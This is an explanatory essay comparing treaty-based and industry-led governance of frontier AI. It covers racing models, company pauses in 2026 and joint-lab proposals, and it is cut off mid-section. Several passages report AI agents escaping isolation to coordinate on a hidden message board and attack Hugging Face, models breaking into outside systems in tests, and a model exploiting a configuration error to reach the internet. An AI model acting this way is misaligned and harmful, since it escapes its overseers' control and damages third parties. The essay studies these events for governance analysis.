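# International cooperation versus corporate collaboration in the governance of advanced AI

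## What the two positions are

The governance of advanced artificial intelligence covers the rules, agreements and institutions through which people decide who builds the most powerful AI systems, how fast, and under what restrictions. Two camps disagree about who should make these decisions. One wants governments to act together through treaties, international agencies or a joint project. The other wants the companies building these systems to act together through common standards and tests and, if necessary, an agreement to slow down.

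### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or other body that trains them. Nearly all frontier developers today are companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all American, provided their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment published in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Elon Musk's SpaceX is also a frontier developer. In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says that frontier models come from a few labs in the United States or China. High costs keep the number of developers small, above all the cost of compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI.

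Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of these are less capable than the most advanced models, but they complicate any scheme of control because nobody can recall the copies once they are released.

Two more terms describe systems that developers hope, or fear, they will build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do, though authors define the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The second term has recently become ambiguous because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, as Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* reports. An American official who uses it may therefore mean only today's AI.

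Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more narrowly as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are created within a given jurisdiction. Both versions are weaker than a pause, which stops development altogether for a time.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

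In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, on cybersecurity problems. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a hub for open AI models. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* takes these figures from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI describes the attack as the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models. Anthropic's chief executive,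 Dario Amodei, granted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could do catastrophic damage. On 12 September he called on the industry to slow down. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined the call the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

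Both camps can cite the July incident as evidence. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's inquiry, confined it to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. It also quotes a member of Congress complaining that companies still report such incidents only if they choose to. This looks bad for self-policing, but the fullest outside account of the attack exists because OpenAI invited outsiders in within weeks, without waiting for a new law. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued in March that rapid progress towards global governance might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The July attack injured nobody and may not be a serious enough crisis to have that effect.

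### Developing AI and limiting it

People who argue about AI governance often treat two questions as one. The first is who develops advanced AI, which includes paying for the data centres, employing the researchers and training the models. The second is who limits that development by deciding which tests a model must pass, how fast the work may go and when it must stop. Answering the first question does not settle the second. Governments could forbid a dangerous training run without owning any chips, and a government laboratory could rush development as recklessly as any company.

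"International cooperation" can mean an international project, in which several governments fund and control a single effort to build advanced AI, or international oversight, in which governments agree on rules and inspections for AI that others, usually companies, build. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) distinguishes between the two. Leader wrote it just after the boardroom fight at OpenAI in late 2023, when some people were calling for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to regulate private developers. He thought regulation was not enough and wanted democratic governments to lead the building of AGI. He proposed that states both build AI and set limits on it, through a national development agency in the United States and an international coalition of democracies that would set global standards, share research and help choose what to work on.

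In the opposite arrangement, corporate collaboration, companies do both. They agree among themselves on standards, testing, information sharing or the speed of AI development. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) gives a pure example, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. The best source on the two mixed arrangements is *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

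| | States set the limits | Companies set the limits |
|---|---|---|
| **States build** | A national AGI agency and a coalition of democracies (Leader) | Nearest fit: a public-private Frontier AI Collaborative that contracts for companies' models (Ho and colleagues) |
| **Companies build** | An Advanced AI Governance Organization that sets standards and may monitor compliance (Ho and colleagues) | Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett) |

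The upper right cell is hard to fill because the idea of paying for a public laboratory and letting industry set its limits has no obvious supporters. A developer that supplies its models under contract would keep some say over how the buyer uses them, but Ho and colleagues want the Collaborative to have a clear mandate and strict controls of its own, and they do not suggest that suppliers should write its rules.

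In late 2026, the world is in the bottom row, towards the right. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), concedes that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks, and he calls the result a fragmented system of "private governance". Some American states have begun to legislate. Most of the current debate is therefore about whether, and how far, to move left along the bottom row. Supporters of an international project want to move up as well.

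### An early map of international bodies

Ho and ten colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities and institutes first listed eight jobs that an international body might do. Four concern the technology itself: safety research, expert consensus, building frontier AI and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute. They then grouped the jobs into four idealised bodies, each with a precedent.

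A Commission on Frontier AI would assess evidence about advanced AI on behalf of governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It would have far less research to assess than the climate panel, whose recent report drew on 14,000 scientific papers. In 2023 there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. Without an established science to constrain the experts, the national interests of the states that nominate them could more easily influence the findings.

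The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and help countries adopt them, and it might also check whether they comply. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or the organization could review national regulators, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. The most intrusive option would be to send inspectors to large data centres, roughly as the IAEA does to nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect each step to be harder to agree on than the last. To give states a reason to join, they suggest that members could refuse to import AI from countries without a certificate, much as they close their airspace to flights from places that fail aviation standards. They worry more about speed, because international standards take years to write, while models that counted as frontier a year earlier were already outdated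 and widely available.

The Frontier AI Collaborative resembles Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries. It would acquire or develop advanced AI and share it with societies that could not afford to build it. More speculatively, it could offer access as a reward for accepting limits. But a general-purpose system useful enough to be worth sharing may be too dangerous to share.

The last proposal is an AI Safety Project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would have its own compute and engineers, and access to companies' models, for research on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. The project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, and the companies might refuse to give it access to their models.

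Only one of the four institutions, the Collaborative, might build frontier AI, and the paper lists even that as a "maybe". The functions it describes are mostly oversight and support. The paper does not argue that its grouping is the most promising one, so the grouping is more useful as a list of tasks than as a plan.

### The two arguments

The strongest case for international cooperation rests on six premises. (1) Harm from frontier AI crosses borders, so no country can protect itself by regulating only the developers on its own soil. (2) Every developer and every state has rivals, so none will slow down much, or for long, on its own. (3) Companies cannot solve this problem by themselves, because a voluntary pact does not bind a member that leaves or a foreign rival that never joined, whereas governments can compel compliance. (4) Governments can also verify compliance with an agreement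 without relying on a party's word, because frontier training needs large amounts of compute that are hard to hide. (5) The leading states, above all the United States and China, would each do better under mutual restraint than in a race. (6) Choices that could change everyone's life need a public mandate, and governments have a better claim to one than company boards. Governments should therefore set the limits together and, some add, build the most powerful systems together.

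The case for corporate collaboration starts from the same facts about the industry. (1) Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so an agreement among them would cover most of the danger at once. (2) They understand their systems best and can revise a standard in weeks, while a treaty takes years, which may be too slow for the technology. (3) Each has selfish reasons to want an agreement, since an accident at one company brings suspicion on all of them, and customers and recruits favour careful companies. (4) Outside evaluators, together with a self-regulatory organisation (an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without a public regulator above it), can turn company promises into credible commitments, which companies will have reason, or be forced, to keep even when they become a burden. (5) Governments are a poor substitute, because they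 race one another too, an agreement among them may restrain only the honest ones, and an authority strong enough to control all advanced AI would itself be dangerous. On this view, companies should set common limits now, and governments should remove the legal obstacles to their doing so.

Both arguments depend on the claim that a single developer cannot safely slow down alone. If one could, either kind of agreement would be less urgent. The arguments differ on who can enforce a joint promise and how soon.

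### Who holds them

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, is the most prominent holder of the international position. At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados in November 2026, he called for talks on a multilateral framework for AI risk. One reason he gave was a version of the sixth premise, that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports similar views from two other leaders. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that only governments willing to legislate could rein in this concentration of power, and Emmanuel Macron wants companies to accept a set of security principles as a condition of market access. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, defend the fifth premise, that restraint is the rational choice for both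 Washington and Beijing.

People who support only corporate collaboration are harder to find. The closest thing to an official endorsement is the White House Accord of September 2026, which technology executives signed with President Trump. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as focused mainly on self-regulation. In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". That statement rejects the case for international cooperation, but it hardly shows a belief that companies should restrain one another.

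Many of the people closest to the dispute hold parts of both positions. Lehane wants frontier companies to build voluntary standards "with or without government support", but he also asks Congress for mandatory rules in the same essay and says that compatible international standards will be necessary. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators, moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and ends with agreements between governments. He wants companies to set standards together because laws take time, but "in parallel with the regulatory route", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was outlining principles for legislation. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' appeal to the US government and added that he would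 like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. The mixture is not new, since the earlier proposals for a governance organisation that Ho and colleagues cite include a 2023 essay by three of OpenAI's leaders.

People in this middle group disagree largely about which approach should come first and which should be the fallback. A voluntary standard may help lead to a law, or it may give legislators an excuse to wait. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is suspicious enough of the industry's motives to ask whether it should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and he notes that the company calling for a slower race is currently ahead.

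Some people hold neither position. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times, though Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published a warning about loss of human control on 22 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted the warning and demanded that Congress act before the end of the year to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She did not mention waiting for other countries or the companies to agree.

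## Why developers find it hard to slow down alone

Both arguments assume that no developer can safely slow down alone. On this view, each developer would prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down by itself loses ground to the rest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a situation in which each player does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

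### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B each choose either to pace or race. The payoffs below cover everything a company cares about, including profit and safety, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Game theorists therefore call racing A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by slowing down. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

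A penalty can change the result. Racing is worth 1 more than pacing, so an expected penalty above 1 makes pacing the better choice whatever the other company does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so a fine of 4 works only if that chance is above 25%. At 30%, a company that races against a pacing rival expects 4 minus 1.2, or 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would get by pacing.

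These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the size of the prize. If racing against a pacing rival had a payoff of 9, the temptation would be 6, and a fine of 4 would not deter anyone even if detection were certain. A company that expects the first AGI to dominate the economy may likewise expect to gain more from racing than it would lose to a fine.

The shared premise also fits a milder game. Suppose the payoff for racing against a pacing rival were only 2.5, because the racer might cause a disaster that would hurt it too. Each company would then pace if it were sure that the other would, and race if it were not. Good evidence of what the other company is doing would be enough, without fines. Which game the companies are playing depends on how much each one fears causing an accident, and their executives probably disagree about that. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers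 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' view that the labs want the government to help verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, which would address both games.

### More competitors, and what they know

Real developers have more than two options, since they can cut corners a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

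A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *se*ε/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, they choose full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

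With enmity (*e*) and µ both at 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, while five teams still face a 60% risk.

The paper's surprising finding is that the risk in its model is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With *e* and µ at 1 again, the risk rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and µ are low. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when teams know only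 their own capability and skill counts for a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

This is awkward for supporters of both treaties and company pacts, since both want developers to disclose more. But the teams in the model learn only about one another's capability, and no agreement binds them. Inspectors would also report what safety precautions each developer was taking, a case the paper doesn't cover. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust, and they suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. An international project would reduce the number of teams, while either kind of agreement might reduce the enmity between them. The model also assumes a single race with one winner and no accidents along the way. The July attack on Hugging Face came out of a test, long before any developer had won, and gave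 the others a warning that teams in the model never get.

### The employees' letter

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies wrote that each company and each country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Their main worry was that AI systems might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

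The letter later reached 1,386 signatories, a small share of the workforce, but they include some very senior people, such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a count from the day of publication that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. He found SpaceX's absence conspicuous.

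These people are well placed to know how strong the pressure is, but they also have a reason to believe in it, because no one can be blamed for carrying on if no developer can slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that the wording played down the danger. thezvi partly agreed, but thought that a blunter text would have won fewer signatures.

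The executives followed in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, even at a cost. This is decent evidence for the first half of the premise, that each lab would like all of them to slow down. It is weaker evidence that any of them would keep to an agreement, because each company in the two-company example gains when the other slows down, and it can endorse slowing down without doing so itself.

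### The pauses that companies made alone

Some companies did slow down in 2026 without waiting for an agreement.

OpenAI started with the systems involved in the July attack. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let workloads resume one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller-scale training continued meanwhile. OpenAI also held back the release of Astra, a new model with strong hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI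 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research," but the only figure it gave was for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

A second pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments so that it could fix the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

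*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which its models practise, for about a month from April. Staff had been producing these tasks faster than anyone could check them, and the company flagged more than 10% of them as faulty during the freeze. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped most work on new features. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, an incident it disclosed on 30 July, Anthropic paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August.

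On 30 November Amodei announced a different kind of delay, postponing the pre-training of Anthropic's next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more and quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused it. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei admits that it will make up for some of the lost time. He says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

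### Do the pauses refute the premise?

They refute the strong claim that competition leaves a company no room to slow down, but they count much less against the weaker claim that no company will slow down much, or for long.

The pauses that have ended lasted weeks, and none was total. Most of them also fixed problems that the company had its own reasons to fix. A developer whose agents break into other firms' computers risks lawsuits and angry customers, and faulty training tasks make worse models. In the two-company example, such a pause raises the company's own payoff whatever its rival does. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety first when it conflicts with speed, from pacing across the field, which it says requires coordination between government and industry.

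The November delay is the best counterexample. It affects the most expensive stage of training, no accident forced it, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier. Even so, the delay, which Anthropic had never promised, is short and has an expected end. In February the company had dropped its open-ended pledge to pause training if capabilities outran its ability to control them, and it defended the change by discussing what happens when one developer pauses, Axios reports. Both decisions are roughly what one would expect of a company that can tolerate losing six weeks but fears losing a year. Amodei used the announcement of the delay to argue that only a law could secure widespread compliance.

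A developer that stayed paused while a rival overtook it would be much stronger evidence against the premise. So far nobody has done so.

### Who must be inside an agreement

The number of developers that have to take part in a joint slowdown depends on how far behind the others are and how long the slowdown lasts.

Suppose the leaders stop for six months while an outsider four months behind them keeps up its old speed. The outsider draws level after four months and is two months ahead when the leaders start again. If the leaders instead halve their speed for those six months, they lose only three months of their lead, and the outsider is still one month behind. An agreement limiting how capable models may become, rather than how fast they improve, would give outsiders even longer to catch up.

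Chinese developers are the outsiders that American officials and companies worry about most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them about six to seven months behind American developers. On that estimate, a six-month American stop would leave them level or a month behind, even if they did not slow down. Open-weight models make the problem harder because people can build on them even in countries whose own companies have agreed to stop, and Axios notes that Chinese ones are closing the gap.

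Companies that are behind may also slow down when the leaders do. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies benefit from following American ones. They can train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American labs have already proven. They can also buy similar training tasks more cheaply, read blog posts about promising techniques and benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. It concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

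That conclusion depends on when the followers lose the advantage of copying the leaders. An outsider can keep copying until it catches up with the leaders' last published work, which in the four-month example takes four of the six months. If it then continues at half speed, it finishes one month ahead. It finishes behind only if it slows down earlier. For example, at half speed throughout, it would gain three months and still be one month behind. The 13-to-14-month figure is for conditions nobody has observed, so it deserves less confidence than the present gap.

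ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits what companies can use, such as compute or AI systems that do AI research. This would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a new generation of models needed ten times as much, a company that gave up half its compute would fall short by only about a third of a generation. In the second, companies keep building but wait longer to release new models. Chinese labs would then have fewer new models to learn from, and the American lead might even grow. But delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, and the July attack involved an unreleased model in an internal test.

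The lag is partly a result of policy. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should avoid wasting it. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. These measures are compatible with pacing, since a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. They also benefit Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, and may increase the enmity that Armstrong and colleagues want to reduce.

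A company can slow down for a few weeks by itself, and the leading American developers could probably slow down for a few months together. Anything much longer needs China's participation, which is one reason the US–China dialogue matters. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the letter, thinks the two countries would be enough to begin with. A pact among the American companies also faces obstacles, including antitrust law, which Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, expects to cause trouble.

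### The case for not slowing down

Some powerful people would not want a slowdown even if everyone joined it. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favour full speed, and Trump opposes international regulation. Anyone who thinks everybody gains from speed would reject the payoffs in the two-company example. If both companies got 3 by racing and 2 by pacing, there would be no dilemma.

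Competition with China is the developers' best argument against slowing down alone. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let a rival take the lead. This argument is weak against a pause of a few weeks, because China's estimated lag is several times as long, but it is strong against a year-long American pause unless China joins or its developers slow down sharply once they have nobody to follow. The argument also describes another prisoner's dilemma, this time between states, and officials in Beijing can make it too. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

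Slowing down also puts money at risk. Axios says that roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A sudden stop could hurt many people who have never worked for an AI company. A serious accident could do the same, and might bring on a much more abrupt stop than any the companies would choose. ChinaTalk accepts that American labs would lose revenue by slowing down, but doubts that it would necessarily go to Chinese labs.

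Others doubt that delay achieves anything. One commenter whom thezvi quotes used to agree, and thought that a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents were speeding up the best safety researchers he knew, and now thinks six extra months might be decisive. His argument works only if researchers are allowed to keep using the agents and companies spend the extra months on safety work.

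The sceptics matter to any agreement even if they are wrong. Meta is a frontier developer in the United States, so it could still get chips legally if a pact left it out. Its staff are divided. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, but he warned that pacing must be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

Trump's administration has been less consistent than his speeches suggest. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, it had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. It did this with few published rules and without asking any other country to do the same.

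## International projects to build advanced AI jointly

An international project would give governments their own AI laboratory. Whether this would ease competition between developers depends on what other developers are still allowed to do. Some proposals would add a public developer to the companies already competing. Others would ban anyone outside the project from training frontier AI, so the project would have no legal competitors.

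### CERN for AI

CERN began in 1954, when twelve European countries pooled their money to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. "CERN for AI" is now a popular slogan, but the people who use it want at least three different things.

The most modest kind of joint project is shared computing power for scientists. Reddel and Pataki complain in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that earlier proposals dealt only with AI in science and universities. The European Commission has described two of its programmes as akin to a CERN for AI: the AI Gigafactories, a series of supercomputers, and a bundle of research grants. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens, who help run a confederation of European AI laboratories, say they think neither deserves the name. They attribute CERN's success to six features: its own treaty, independence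 from industry and from any single government, a council with both a scientist and a political delegate from each member, stable funding over decades, one main site, and a flow of researchers who take what they have learned back home.

A second meaning is joint research on making AI safe. The AI Safety Project described by Ho and colleagues would do this research using companies' models, without competing with the companies. The third meaning is a public laboratory that builds frontier AI itself. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes this option in the most detail.

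Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the EU countries and their partners in the European Economic Area found the laboratory together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later as partial members, paying less and working only on less sensitive research. The budget of €30–35 billion over three years comes from *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the same Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. About €25 billion of it would go on data centres, and the EU, member governments and private partners would share the cost. The budget is large for a public laboratory but much smaller than the $80 billion that Microsoft alone planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues answer that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown how far a newcomer with relatively little money could get with new training methods.

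Each member country would send one political representative to a governing board. A country's voting power would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the director and approve the release of powerful models but stay out of daily management. Companies could fund programmes in return for some of the intellectual property, but would only advise the board. Researchers would work on programmes lasting five to seven years under programme directors with unusual freedom, as at ARPA, the American defence research agency. The more sensitive programmes would stay in-house.

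The laboratory would restrict access to its models as they became more dangerous. It would first release the models' trained parameters, or weights, publicly. Later it would license the weights to vetted firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them only remotely.

This is not a CERN by Hoos and Irgens' test either. It takes private money, may give the Commission a tie-breaking seat, and would be a Joint Undertaking under existing EU law, with no treaty of its own. Some of these differences are probably improvements, since a treaty takes years to negotiate and a Joint Undertaking can pay the salaries AI researchers expect.

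The project Europe has launched is much smaller. On 2 December 2026 France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland announced the European Future AI Initiative, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The states would pool computing time through a public consortium, which would own a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory would hire the researchers and choose the projects. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

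The planned computing time seems too small for frontier AI, which is how Telecompaper describes the work. The seven states are considering 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips were Nvidia H100s, a common type from 2022, running at 40% of their top speed, a year's allowance would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations used to measure training runs. Newer chips would do several times better, but the laboratory plans to divide the time among many projects, on subjects such as simulation and models of the physical world. It hasn't yet decided how openly to publish its results.

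None of these versions would slow any company down. The Centre for Future Generations hopes that RAISE, an EU scheme for AI in science, could supply the research hub of its proposed institution, but a research hub has no power over anyone else. A public frontier laboratory would add another team to the race, which usually raises the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Petropoulos and colleagues hope that such a laboratory would set an example of careful work and lead others to compete to be careful. That could happen, but only if customers valued the care enough to make companies copy it.

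### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose making one laboratory the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. They argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because a system could become dangerous during training, so someone must monitor the training and be able to stop it. They want development banned elsewhere because safer designs reduce performance, and a careful laboratory would therefore lose to careless competitors.

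Member governments would enforce the ban by ordering cloud companies, which already track the size of training runs, to refuse any run above a set compute limit. Export controls and a directory of advanced chips would make it harder for non-members to build their own data centres. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes two thresholds. Below the lower one, nothing would change. Between the two, a developer would have to convince a regulator that its system was safe before building it. Above the upper one, only MAGIC could train models.

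Miotti sets the upper threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of ChatGPT in 2023, which is now outdated. As Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, President Biden's 2023 executive order only asked companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times higher. Under Miotti's cap, the new European laboratory could not use even 1% of one year's computing time on a single model. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit further as algorithms improve and the same capabilities require less compute. They also promise that most AI work would continue undisturbed, but that will become harder each year as the limit falls.

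Researchers at MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would move on to slightly more capable models if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in separate groups on machines cut off from the internet, under background checks and monitoring of their private lives. A researcher who leaked secrets could go to prison, and one who left could not do similar work elsewhere. The site would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. The paper also considers a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which might produce more ideas but would be harder to guard.

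All countries could join, ideally with the United States and China leading. They would first share scientific results, such as new medicines, and later also income from general-purpose systems. Only selected researchers would see the sensitive work. Companies could keep selling narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, but could no longer develop the most advanced ones. The paper doesn't specify a budget or a voting rule, which governments would probably argue about first.

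Miotti also proposes a "kill switch", a procedure for officials to detect a dangerous system, raise the alarm and order companies to stop training it or withdraw it. Governments would hold regular drills, perhaps taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Any country with large data centres could try this now, without the rest of the plan.

Hausenloy and colleagues openly set political feasibility aside. Miotti's timetable had most major AI powers signing a treaty within a year of the British AI summit of November 2023, but they signed no such treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests and a possible oversight body in September 2026.

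### Intelsat for AGI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note that includes a draft treaty, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a plan that starts from what the US government might accept. The plan takes its name and much of its structure from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

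MacAskill's two main aims are to secure a temporary monopoly on building AGI, so that the builders can slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken, and to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts.

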